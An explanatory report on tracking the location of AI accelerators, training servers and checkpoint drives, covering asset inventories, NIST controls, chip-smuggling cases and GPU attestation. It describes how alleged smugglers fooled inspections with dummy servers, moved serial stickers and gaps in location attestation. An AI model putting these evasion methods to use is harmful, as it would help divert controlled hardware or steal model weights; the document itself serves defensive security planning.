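# Tracking the Location of AI Accelerators and Training Servers

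## What is tracked, and how ordinary device tracking works

Location tracking for AI hardware means keeping an independently verifiable record of where the computers that train and run AI models are and who holds them. Owners worry mostly about theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model. A stolen drive can therefore cost its owner far more than the price of the drive. Governments worry about diversion of the machines themselves, in which a server sold to a permitted buyer ends up with one that export law excludes. Companies have tracked laptops, phones and office servers for decades, and most will already have those tracking tools when they acquire AI hardware.

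### From chip to cluster

The accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, is the smallest item that deserves its own record. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also lists Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and several others. Manufacturers put high-bandwidth memory, a fast stacked kind, in the same package as the accelerator, so this memory moves with the chip, unlike the removable memory sticks in an office computer.

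A training server holds several accelerators, often eight, along with ordinary processors, their memory (host memory), network cards and drives. Fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink connect the accelerators. Unlike most office laptops, the server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart the server, update its firmware and read its temperature, power draw and fan speed, even when the main operating system is not working.

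Servers sit in racks, tall cabinets that also hold switches and power equipment. Some manufacturers sell a full rack as one product. A cluster is a set of racks on a shared high-speed network that can work on a single job. Clusters at the largest sites have tens of thousands of accelerators. A cluster can also span several buildings. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which connects data centres in different places over dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together. Because a cluster may have several locations, a useful record has to give the location of each server or chip.

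The storage system is another group of machines, filled with drives. Guo and Tomlinson describe it in layers: fast local drives inside the servers, then shared file and block storage, and object storage at the bottom. Object storage is cheaper, keeps each item as a unit with its own identifier, and can grow to exabytes.

### Which parts keep the weights when the power goes off

While a model runs, its weights sit in accelerator memory, usually after passing through host memory from a drive. Both are forms of dynamic memory, which normally loses its contents within seconds of losing power, though chilling the chips can extend this to minutes. A thief who unplugs and ships an accelerator therefore gets its computing power but not the weights. Data can remain in memory while the power is on, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that if an operator fails to clear accelerator memory between customers, the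 next customer may be able to read what the last one left.

A server's drives can hold copies of a model's weights. Training teams save copies, called checkpoints, during and after training, and they do so often because hardware at this scale often fails. Guo and Tomlinson write that failures happen daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can halt a training run of several weeks. Copies therefore accumulate on local drives, in shared storage and in backups. Weights can also reach a drive without anyone deciding to save them, for instance when a crashed server writes its host memory to disk. Security staff call any part that keeps data without power a data-bearing device. The term also covers firmware chips, which hold settings and perhaps credentials but are far too small to store a large model.

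A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, the weights need at least eleven accelerators, so no single one holds a usable model. A single 4-terabyte drive, small enough for a jacket pocket, can hold all of it. Large storage systems often spread each file over many drives, so a thief who takes one may get only fragments. Losing a local drive that a training server uses as a cache is worse, because it may well contain all the weights.

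### How companies track laptops, phones and servers

Device tracking starts with the asset inventory, the record of what hardware an organisation has, where it is and who is responsible for it. A laptop's entry gives its serial number, its model and the employee who carries it, while a server's gives its building, room, rack and slot. Staff scan or type in these details at delivery, and the entry stays accurate until somebody moves the machine without updating the record. *Automation Support for Security Assessments* (Dempsey and Moore) treats hardware inventory as a comparison between the devices that ought to be on the network (the desired state) and those that automated tools find there (the actual state), with any mismatch counted as a defect to investigate.

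Information about a device's actual state comes largely from management agents, small programs that the IT department installs before it hands a device out. Every few minutes or hours, the agent connects to a management server, sends the device's serial number, software version, encryption status and network address, and collects any waiting instructions. A company usually cannot open a connection to a laptop behind a home router, so an instruction stays in a queue until the laptop next connects. Phone makers run push services that prompt a device to check in sooner, but a phone that is off or out of coverage does not receive the prompt.

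Each check-in updates the device's last known network address, which roughly indicates its location. Commercial databases match public addresses to a country fairly well and to a city less well, and a laptop on a virtual private network appears to be wherever that network's exit is. The address is more useful on the company's own premises, where the company can trace it to a particular wireless access point or network socket.

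Phones can find their position with satellite receivers. Most laptops don't have these and estimate their position from Wi-Fi instead. The laptop lists the access points it can detect and their signal strengths, and a positioning service compares the list with a map of known access points. The estimate is often accurate to within tens of metres in a city, but the method may give no result on an empty road.

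Ordinary servers usually can't be located by satellite or Wi-Fi, because satellite signals seldom get through the walls and steel of a data centre and servers don't need Wi-Fi cards. A company knows where a server is because its inventory lists the server's slot and the server is connected to a particular network switch port. Servers are supposed to be on all the time, so a monitoring system can raise an alarm within minutes if one disconnects from its port. The same alarm would be less useful for a laptop, which has probably gone offline because someone closed it.

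The device's own software supplies all of these clues except the switch port, so anyone with full control of the machine can remove the agent or feed it false readings. Office IT departments accept this weakness because the person holding the laptop is nearly always an employee who wants it found or, failing that, a thief who wants to sell it quickly. They rarely deal with someone who would go to some trouble to make a machine appear to be in another country.

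When a device goes missing, the company can send a command to lock or wipe it, which takes effect only if the device comes back online. A remote lock shuts the user out until someone enters a code. A remote wipe erases the data, which can be very fast on an encrypted drive because the agent only has to destroy the decryption key.

### Why losing a laptop is usually cheap

A stolen device may never receive a remote lock or wipe command, so encryption provides most of the protection. Full-disk encryption scrambles everything on the drive, and a thief without the key can't read it. The company buys another laptop and restores the employee's files from a backup. Breach-notification laws in many US states reflect similar thinking, covering personal data that was unencrypted or was taken along with its key.

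Encryption protects the data on a lost laptop only under certain conditions. The laptop must be off or properly locked, since a machine that is only asleep may still have its key in memory, where a skilled attacker can sometimes get it. The passcode must resist guessing. The company must also cancel the device's saved logins, or the laptop remains a way into other systems. When these conditions are met, as they mostly are in a well-run office, the company loses about the price of a replacement, and finding the laptop is a convenience. However, encryption does not stop a new holder from erasing a machine and using it. This matters little for a laptop, but it matters a great deal for a training server, because people divert those in order to use them.

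### Location in the US catalogue of controls

US federal agencies choose their security measures from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that most people cite as SP 800-53. Companies may use it voluntarily. NIST calls each measure a control, and a number in brackets marks an enhancement that strengthens a basic control. Two entries deal directly with tracking hardware by location.

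CM-8(8), automated location tracking, is part of NIST's control on inventories. It requires only that an organisation "support the tracking of system components by geographic location" using automated mechanisms of its choice. NIST says the purpose is to make the inventory more accurate and to help find a compromised component, and the person responsible for it, more quickly. It doesn't specify how precise the location must be, how often it must be recorded or how it must be proved, so a nightly script that copies each device's last network address into a spreadsheet could arguably comply.

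PE-20, asset monitoring and tracking, is a physical security control. Open Security Architecture's *PE-20 Asset Monitoring and Tracking*, a copy of the control, has three blanks for the organisation to fill in: which location technologies to use, which assets to track, and within which controlled areas. The aim is to keep critical equipment where it is authorised to be. One way to do this would be to put radio tags on servers and readers at the doors of a data hall. Because the organisation tracks assets "within" areas it has defined, tracking under PE-20 can show that a server has left the hall, but the control does not require the organisation to find out where the server went. NIST adds a note on privacy to both controls.

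Whether anyone has to adopt these controls depends on a companion volume, SP 800-53B. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), as it is titled, sorts the catalogue into starting sets for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high harm, plus a separate set for privacy. Neither CM-8(8) nor PE-20 is in any of these four sets. The table lists them with some neighbouring controls.

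| Control | Subject | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-8 | Inventory of system components | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CM-8(8) | Automated location tracking | No | No | No |
| CM-12 | Where information is stored and processed | No | Yes | Yes |
| PE-16 | Delivery and removal of equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PE-18 | Placement of components within a site | No | No | Yes |
| PE-20 | Asset monitoring and tracking | No | No | No |
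| AC-19(5) | Encryption of mobile devices | No | Yes | Yes |
| MP-6(8) | Remote purging or wiping | No | No | No |

The position has not changed since 2020. NIST updated the catalogue in August 2025 but did not revise either control or change the baselines. An organisation can choose to add either control to its own baseline, and one with expensive hardware probably should.

The table is consistent with the economics of lost laptops, whatever NIST's reasons were. At the moderate level, an agency must encrypt its mobile devices but need not be able to locate or wipe them. The entry most obviously useful to an AI developer is CM-12, which requires an organisation to document which components hold specified information, which could include model weights. The resulting list would identify the drives that hold the weights, but it would not show whether those drives are still in their recorded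 locations.

NIST has not yet closed this gap in its guidance for AI. The agency is writing a series of overlays, which are ready-made adjustments to the baselines for particular kinds of system. The project's page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a name that dates from October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". As of 20 October, the page listed a concept paper and an annotated outline but no public draft. NIST had planned to issue the first drafts by the end of June.

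In its outline on the use of predictive AI, NIST (2026) works through eleven controls as examples and names several dozen more as candidates. They include environmental alarms, component provenance and checks that components are authentic. CM-8(8) and PE-20 do not appear. Their absence may mean little, because NIST describes the list as incomplete. But NIST also assumes that users already have the moderate baseline in place, and that baseline does not include them either. A later volume for AI developers seems a more likely place for them. As NIST (2025) outlined it, that volume would map the catalogue to existing guidance on secure software development and on the misuse of powerful models, which suggests little attention to where the machines are. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building and the supply chain to a companion effort, and the chain-of-custody records they want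 are for data.

### One laptop, lost and wiped

A hypothetical example shows how the ordinary tools work together. An analyst leaves the office on a Tuesday evening with a company laptop worth $1,500. The laptop's agent last checked in at 17:52 over the office Wi-Fi and recorded that disk encryption was on. At 19:30 the analyst gets home, realises the laptop is still on the train, and phones the service desk.

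The company learns from that phone call that the laptop is missing. Its automatic alert goes off only after a laptop has not checked in for 14 days, to allow for holidays. The technician finds the serial number in the inventory, confirms the encryption status from the last check-in, cancels the analyst's saved logins and queues a lock command. They can't look up the laptop's position because it is asleep and offline.

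At 07:12 the next morning, somebody opens the laptop at a station where the analyst often works. It automatically joins the station's Wi-Fi, which it has used before, and the agent checks in. The lock takes effect. The network address belongs to the railway company, and the Wi-Fi estimate puts the laptop within about 50 metres of the ticket hall. The technician rings the lost property office, which doesn't have it. A wipe will protect the data for certain, but it will also remove the agent, so the technician won't be able to locate the laptop again. Nothing on the drive is irreplaceable and the company has little interest in pursuing a thief, so the technician queues the wipe. At 07:40 the agent collects the command, confirms it, destroys the disk key and stops reporting.

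By noon the analyst has a new laptop and yesterday's files. If the old laptop had never come back online, the wipe command would still be queued, and the company would have lost the same $1,500.

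## Deciding which hardware needs stricter location controls

The company in the laptop example could stop looking because the machine cost only $1,500 to replace. Losing AI hardware can do far more harm, and the kind of harm depends on the part. Someone who takes a drive may also get the model stored on it. An accelerator gives whoever takes it computing power, even if it holds no data. If a server is out of its owner's sight for a weekend, someone can add something to it before it is returned. These dangers (theft of weights, diversion and tampering) require different records, and an organisation that applies the strictest controls to everything will waste most of its effort.

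### Which parts each danger attaches to

Stolen hardware can expose model weights only if it includes a device that stores data without power, because accelerator memory loses its contents when the power is cut. Even a whole training server follows this rule. Its eight accelerators may together hold a complete model while it runs, but a thief who unplugs the server and takes it gets the model only if its drives also hold a copy.

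The accelerators create the risk of diversion, because buyers barred by export law want their computing power and can get drives anywhere. Accelerators are also expensive. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a reported order of about 2,400 Nvidia H100 accelerators for $120 million, or $50,000 for each accelerator and $400,000 for a server with eight.

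Tampering is a risk for any part that runs its own firmware and will later connect to the systems that hold the model weights. Someone left alone with a server for a few hours could rewrite the firmware of its baseboard management controller or swap its network card for a doctored one. Once the owner returns the server to service, the altered part may be able to copy weights or pass on credentials. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe US intelligence staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing surveillance tools and sending the equipment on to customers.

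An alarm for missing hardware is of little use against tampering, because it stops when the machine returns, which is when a machine that has been tampered with becomes a threat. The owner needs to know where the machine was throughout its absence and who had access to it. The owner of a checkpoint drive may only need to know that it has left its slot. For an exported accelerator, the important facts are which country it is in and who is using it.

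### A trillion weights on one drive

Stored at one byte per weight instead of two, the trillion-weight model described earlier takes up 1 terabyte. Manufacturers sell data-centre drives that hold more than 100 terabytes. A fast drive that writes 5 gigabytes a second can store a copy of the model in 200 seconds. A checkpoint from the middle of training may be several times larger because it also stores running averages that the team needs to resume training, but a thief who only wants to run the model can leave those out.

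The cost of training such a model depends heavily on its design, but it can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. If the model uses all of its trillion weights for every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, it needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second over a long run, training takes about 83 million accelerator-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per accelerator-hour, that would cost about $170 million.

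Many models of this size are cheaper to train because they use only some of their weights for each token. If a model uses one twentieth of them, the same calculation gives about $8 million. Both figures leave out staff, data, failed experiments and any later rounds of training, so a leading developer probably spends a good deal more. Even $8 million is thousands of times the likely price of the drive.

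A model's training cost is only a guide to the harm from theft of its weights. A thief who steals a drive of published weights gains only the drive. If the weights are unpublished, the thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its safeguards, which may do more harm than the loss of the investment.

### Stolen hardware and stolen weights

The reported thefts of AI hardware are for resale. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, describes the theft of more than $7 million worth of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse in December 2024, one day before their delivery to a server maker. The supply-chain monitoring company Overhaul has recorded more than $150 million in losses of AI cargo since it began counting. Experts quoted by Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data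 Center Equipment*, put the losses since June 2026 alone at over $100 million. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* describes thieves who also take over online accounts and fake GPS signals, and who send hardware on to China.

There appears to be no public case of anyone obtaining a model's weights by taking the hardware that held them. The cargo thefts are weak evidence either way, since equipment on its way to a customer has usually not stored a model yet. A developer might also fail to notice a missing drive, or prefer not to announce it. The case for tracking checkpoint drives therefore rests on how much harm a single loss could do and how easy the theft would be, rather than on past incidents. This justifies cheap measures on a small number of drives, but is a poor argument for an expensive programme covering every drive a company owns.

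Most attackers would probably copy the weights over a network and never touch the hardware. Copying 1 terabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes, no drive goes missing, and the thief can be in another country. The main public study of weight theft, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND in 2024, treats taking hardware as one route among many. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct attack methods. A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells lists unauthorised physical access alongside categories such as faulty security settings and network access. SecurityWeek reported that RAND's researchers also concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

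A developer with a limited budget should therefore secure its network and staff accounts before it buys door readers for drives. But physical controls matter more as network controls improve. One defence against remote copying is to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 1 megabit a second, a terabyte takes about three months to copy out, so it becomes faster for a technician to carry out a drive. The RAND recommendations seem to reflect this. According to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*, they include physical security and security during transport at the highest of their five security levels.

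The objection also applies only to weights, because nobody can copy an accelerator over a network. An excluded buyer can rent one remotely, which a location check won't reveal, but a buyer who wants to own the hardware has to move it.

### What the record of diversion proves

Diversion has a much longer public record than theft of weights, although courts have confirmed only a small part of it. In the clearest case, the owner of a Houston company had pleaded guilty by December 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). The plea agreement covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Prosecutors allege that a wider network tried to smuggle at least $160 million worth of chips and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan.

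A much larger case has yet to reach trial. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others over $2.5 billion worth of servers that allegedly went to China through a front company. Epoch AI points out that prosecutors explicitly traced only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025.

The case now also involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power. By November 2025, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since it was founded in 2023. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of 50,000 is suspicious but doesn't prove smuggling, since some equipment could have been in storage or in transit. Tom's Hardware reported that Singapore's government has confirmed it is investigating possible export violations.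 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked for its sales records (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*).

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the Super Micro case. They accuse the defendants of diverting servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, among others (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment*, 2026). This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). The new defendant faces three conspiracy charges. He and another defendant are fugitives, and the co-founder is awaiting trial. The charges do not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence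 that Huang broke the law (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026).

Huang had testified to Congress a few days before these charges. *Nvidia CEO draws GOP rebuke after 12-hour grilling* (Curi, 2026) quotes his prepared statement for a closed House interview on 1 December, in which he wrote that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". By the end of that day, according to a Democratic committee member, he had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone there. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that he repeated this publicly on 3 December, but said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating. It also reports that checking was difficult because servers often sat in boxes at data centres for weeks or months before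 anyone set them up, and Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to look in all of them.

Huang's concession establishes that Nvidia's chips are diverted, but not how much diversion happens or who was responsible. Nvidia evidently could not find this out from its own sales records.

### How many chips

The best-known estimate, about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, comes from Grunewald and Fist. It is the median of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They calculated it with a probabilistic model of two smuggling routes, not from a count of confirmed cases. The model combines factors such as the number of sellers and how many chips each one sells in a year, with values taken from press reports. As a partial check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips and servers. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total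 of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings are probably fake and that the largest sales would never appear there.

The range is wide because the estimate multiplies uncertain factors. Epoch AI, which reused much of the method, estimated that there were probably between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high figures give 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but inputs this uncertain cannot produce a precise answer.

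Epoch AI's own median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 660,000 H100-equivalents, a measure that counts a more powerful chip as several H100s. That is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. For 2024 alone, the study estimates 169,000 chips, not far from the CNAS figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one half of Epoch AI's model is based on the structure and several inputs of the CNAS model.

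The other half starts from known allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and scales them up, assuming that roughly a quarter of diversion becomes known. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine tenths of that total, and neither has been tried. Epoch AI treated them as separate in April 2026, but the December charges link them, so the total may count some servers twice. The researchers allowed for doubt about Megaspeed by letting its contribution fall to zero in some runs of the model.

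A reasonable estimate from this evidence is tens of thousands of chips in 2024, and more than 100,000 is plausible. Even 10,000 chips would justify tracking accelerators individually, since at $50,000 each they would be worth $500 million.

### How the alleged schemes got past inspections

The reported methods are more useful than the totals for deciding what to track. In the $120 million order, according to the press investigation that Grunewald and Fist summarise, a broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a Malaysian shell company and rented space in a Malaysian data centre. The accelerators stayed there for some weeks to satisfy any Nvidia inspectors, and then left for China. A single location check during those weeks would have correctly placed them in Malaysia without revealing that they were bound for China.

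In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China, as The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports. An inspector who counts boxes or reads their printed serial numbers could miss the substitution. Other smugglers have left the server in place and removed its accelerators after the inspection, according to Tom's Hardware. A record that tracks only the server would not show the removal.

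Office asset tracking usually records whole machines rather than their parts, relies on labels to identify them, and treats a device as still in place until someone reports otherwise. To correct these weaknesses, stricter controls on accelerators need a separate record for each chip, proof of which chip it is, and repeated checks.

### Five kinds of hardware compared

The table compares the hardware most likely to cause serious harm with the kinds that ordinary tracking already handles. The legal duties listed are typical, but they vary by country and chip.

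| | Harm if lost | Ability to report its position | Normal movement | Legal duties | Who wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Usually the price of a replacement, if encrypted | Good while online, through Wi-Fi and its agent | Daily | Notice of a breach if readable personal data is lost | Employer |
| Ordinary server | Replacement, lost service, perhaps customer data | Network connection shows its place in the building | Rare | Data protection and breach notice | Owner and its customers |
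| Training server | Hundreds of thousands of dollars, computing power for an excluded user, perhaps weights on local drives | Good while connected, none in a box | Delivery, repair, resale | Export rules, and data duties if it holds personal data | Owner, lenders, manufacturer, export authorities |
| Loose accelerator | Tens of thousands of dollars and its computing power, but no weights | None until someone installs it in a working server | Delivery, repair, resale | Export rules | Owner, manufacturer, export authorities |
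| Checkpoint drive | Possibly the whole model | None of its own; the server can report that it has gone | Almost none, apart from replacement and disposal | Mostly contracts; possibly duties to report AI incidents | Model's developer |

A loose accelerator and a checkpoint drive, the two smallest items, are also the least able to report their location, because they have no battery, radio or network connection of their own. The owner can't query either one after it leaves its server, so the controls have to work at the moment of removal. The drive depends almost entirely on these controls, because a thief can plug it into a computer that never goes online. An accelerator is useless until it is installed in a server, and a training server often needs a network, so a later check has some chance of reaching it.

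How often a device normally moves also matters. A checkpoint drive, unlike a laptop, should hardly ever move, so any unplanned movement warrants an immediate response. False alarms will be too rare for staff to start ignoring them.

### A rule for sorting hardware into tiers

An organisation can sort its hardware into tiers by what a new holder could do with each item. Three tiers are probably enough, and descriptive names are easier to apply than numbers.

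The weights tier contains every storage device that may hold a usable copy of unpublished weights, including checkpoint storage, backups and the local drives of training servers. The owner records each device by serial number and slot, raises an alarm within minutes if one disappears, and keeps every device on site until nobody can read the weights on it. Losing a drive is less serious if it is encrypted and its key is stored elsewhere, but the owner still needs to know it is missing.

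The compute tier contains accelerators that export law restricts and the servers that house them. Owners may add others because they are expensive. Each accelerator has its own record, and the evidence of its position must be hard for its holder to fake, because when an accelerator is diverted, the holder is often responsible. Exempting small orders would be a mistake. Epoch AI's list of cases includes one seller with 60 chips and a student with six, and the journalists whose reports it draws on found many dealers who sold a few dozen a month.

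Everything else belongs in the ordinary tier, where the tools for office laptops and servers are adequate. This tier includes drives that hold only publicly downloadable models, and researchers' laptops that hold no unpublished weights. If a researcher copies unpublished weights onto a laptop, it moves to the weights tier.

A machine is assigned the strictest tier of any part inside it. A training server with cached weights on its drives is therefore in the weights tier. If a technician removes the drives and keeps them on site, the server drops to the compute tier and can go out for repair. Large storage systems are harder to classify because a single drive may hold only fragments of a model. It is safer to treat each drive as if it held the whole model unless the owner has checked that one drive is useless alone.

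Tampering needs a separate rule that covers all three tiers, since a cheap network card can be as dangerous as an expensive server. If a device will connect to systems that hold weights, and its record has a gap during which no trusted person was responsible for it, it stays disconnected until someone has checked it, even if it is in the correct rack.

Suppose a company owns 500 training servers, each with eight accelerators and eight local drives, and runs its unpublished model on 20 of them. All 4,000 accelerators go into the compute tier. If the company keeps the weights off the other 480 servers, the weights tier contains only 160 of the 4,000 local drives, the central checkpoint store, and its backups. The strictest controls then cover a few hundred devices. If engineers copy the model to whichever server is free, the company soon has to treat all 4,000 drives as sensitive, so its inventory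 has to record what each drive has held as well as where it is.

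## Giving each device an identity that can be checked

An inventory entry links a name to a place, for example accelerator 2317 to a slot in rack 14. The entry is useful only if the object in that slot is accelerator 2317. If someone has transferred the name to a different object, an accurate location check can still find the wrong object in that slot.

Printed labels are the easiest identifiers to move from one device to another. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that surveillance cameras filmed two people removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the boxes of dummy servers. Whoever controls the operating system can also fake an electronic serial number by altering the program that reports it. An administrator can usually change a network card's hardware address with one command. An internet address belongs to the connection,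 so it doesn't move with the machine.

Anyone who can read one of these names can copy it. A secret key inside a chip is much harder to copy, because the chip can prove that it holds the key without revealing it.

### How a chip proves which chip it is

The proof uses a pair of keys. The chip keeps the private key and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. A certificate signed by the manufacturer confirms that a particular public key belongs to one of its chips.

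Nvidia has published only part of its design, so researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed more of it by experimenting on H100s. According to their paper, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia burns a unique, permanent identity key into fuses in each GPU during manufacture, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it. When the GPU starts up, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, the attestation key. A measurement is a short digital fingerprint of a piece of software or a setting, and changing even one bit of the original gives a completely different fingerprint. The attestation key therefore changes whenever the measured firmware changes.

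Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and software, which another party then checks. Nvidia offers this check in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will require it of neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States. The description by Nvidia, with details from Gu and colleagues, gives these steps:

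1. An agent on the server asks the GPU for its measurements. The request includes a fresh random number.
2. The GPU puts the measurements and the random number into a report and signs it with the attestation key. On the H100, the report has 64 measurement records.
3. The agent sends the report and the GPU's certificates over a secure channel to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service follows the certificates from the attestation key back to Nvidia's own root certificate, and checks that Nvidia has not revoked any of them.
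5. The service compares the measurements with reference values, which Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware. It returns a pass or a fail, and the owner sees the result on a dashboard.

Fleet Intelligence runs the check daily or whenever the owner requests it. Because of the random number, a holder who removes the GPU cannot pass the check by resending a good report saved earlier.

The holder can switch the agent off, as on a laptop, but can't forge a valid report without the GPU's key. The owner or manufacturer therefore has to treat a missing report as a reason to investigate. Signing reports does very little good if a server that stops sending them just disappears from the dashboard.

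Nvidia makes the chip, issues the certificates, sets the reference values and runs the checking service. A customer who doesn't want to rely on Nvidia for all of this can use a separate Intel service, which can check the H100 and the newer B200. Nvidia publishes its reference values for anyone to download, according to a wiki page of the internet standards body IETF. An owner could therefore build its own checker, but would still have to trust Nvidia's certificates.

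### What a pass leaves open

According to Nvidia, passing the check proves that the hardware is genuine and is running authentic Nvidia firmware. The check does not prove where the hardware is, because none of the fields it returns gives a location. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists these fields, which include a unique identifier, the hardware model, the firmware and driver versions, and whether debugging functions are on. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a 2026 paper on identifying rented GPUs, also states that Nvidia's scheme does not prove location.

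The report's network address may not show where the device is, because a server in Malaysia could forward the request to a GPU in China and return the GPU's genuine answer. Evidence of location has to come from another source, and it has to involve the same key, or it may describe a different machine.

A pass doesn't prove that the GPU is the expected one either. If a technician takes an accelerator home and replaces it with another genuine one running approved firmware, the server will still pass. The swap can be detected by comparing the GPU's unique identifier with the inventory, but an owner who stores only the pass or fail result won't have the identifier to compare.

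A healthy GPU can also fail the check. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia repairs faulty memory by permanently disabling the bad channels, which changes the measurements, and older drivers don't recognise the change as legitimate. For a company with 4,000 accelerators, a daily false alarm rate of one in a thousand would mean four false alarms a day. Staff should update the software and repeat the check before they suspect tampering, but they can confirm immediately that the accelerator is still in its slot.

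### Support in different generations of chip

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service monitors three generations of accelerators, listed here from oldest to newest: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell (which includes the B200) and Vera Rubin. The service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

Fleet Intelligence excludes Hopper GPUs from attestation, although the chips support it. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process as identical on Hopper and Blackwell. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that on Hopper the check confirms that the GPU is running in confidential-computing mode, which protects data from whoever operates the server. An owner of H100s can therefore set up its own checks, but a manufacturer that relies on Fleet Intelligence will get only ordinary readings from them, such as temperature and power use, without the signed proof of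 identity. This gap matters because the accelerators in the Houston smuggling case were H100s.

AMD's brochure for the MI350 series advertises secure boot, which allows only trusted firmware to run, and a form of identity and attestation called DICE, which AMD presents as a way to verify that a GPU is authentic. DICE is an industry standard in which a chip derives its key from a built-in secret and a measurement of the first changeable firmware it runs, much as Nvidia's GPUs derive their attestation key. As with Nvidia's GPUs, verifying that a chip is authentic does not show where it is.

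The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, warns that a device's identity key pair changes if any input used to derive it changes. Any certificate for the old key is then useless. A legitimate firmware update could therefore make a known device appear unknown to the inventory, so staff need to record the new key as part of the update.

Accelerators without a built-in identity key have to be identified another way. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* proposes recognising individual GPUs by small differences in memory timing. This method needs neither special hardware nor a key from the manufacturer, but it is a research proposal, and chips with a key are preferable where the owner has a choice.

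### Binding the parts together

Eight passes from a server show that it can reach eight genuine accelerators, but not that they are the same eight as last month or that the network cards and drives are the originals. To check this, the owner needs a trustworthy list of the parts that belong in the server.

Some manufacturers sign such a list at the factory. NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021), a security review that Dell commissioned, describes Dell's process. Once a server is complete, Dell runs a program that collects identifying details of its parts, signs the list and stores it in the baseboard management controller. On delivery, the customer starts the server from a trusted copy of an operating system and runs Dell's checking tool. The tool verifies the signature, makes the controller prove that it holds the right private key, collects the details again and reports any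 mismatch.

This catches an ordinary swap, but the list is only as reliable as the details the parts supply. In 2021, NCC Group found that only the controller and the TPM (a security chip found in most servers) could prove their identity with a key. Most makers of other parts had not yet built in strong attestation. A doctored network card that reported the original's serial number might well have passed.

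More parts now have their own keys. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers its network cards from the ConnectX-7 onwards and a recent NVLink switch. Some drives have them too. In *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a NIST guide, Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) connected three Seagate drives to a server and had each one sign a challenge with a key whose certificate Seagate had installed at the factory. This is valuable for a drive that holds checkpoints, because a thief can't hide the theft by leaving a blank drive of the same model with a copied label.

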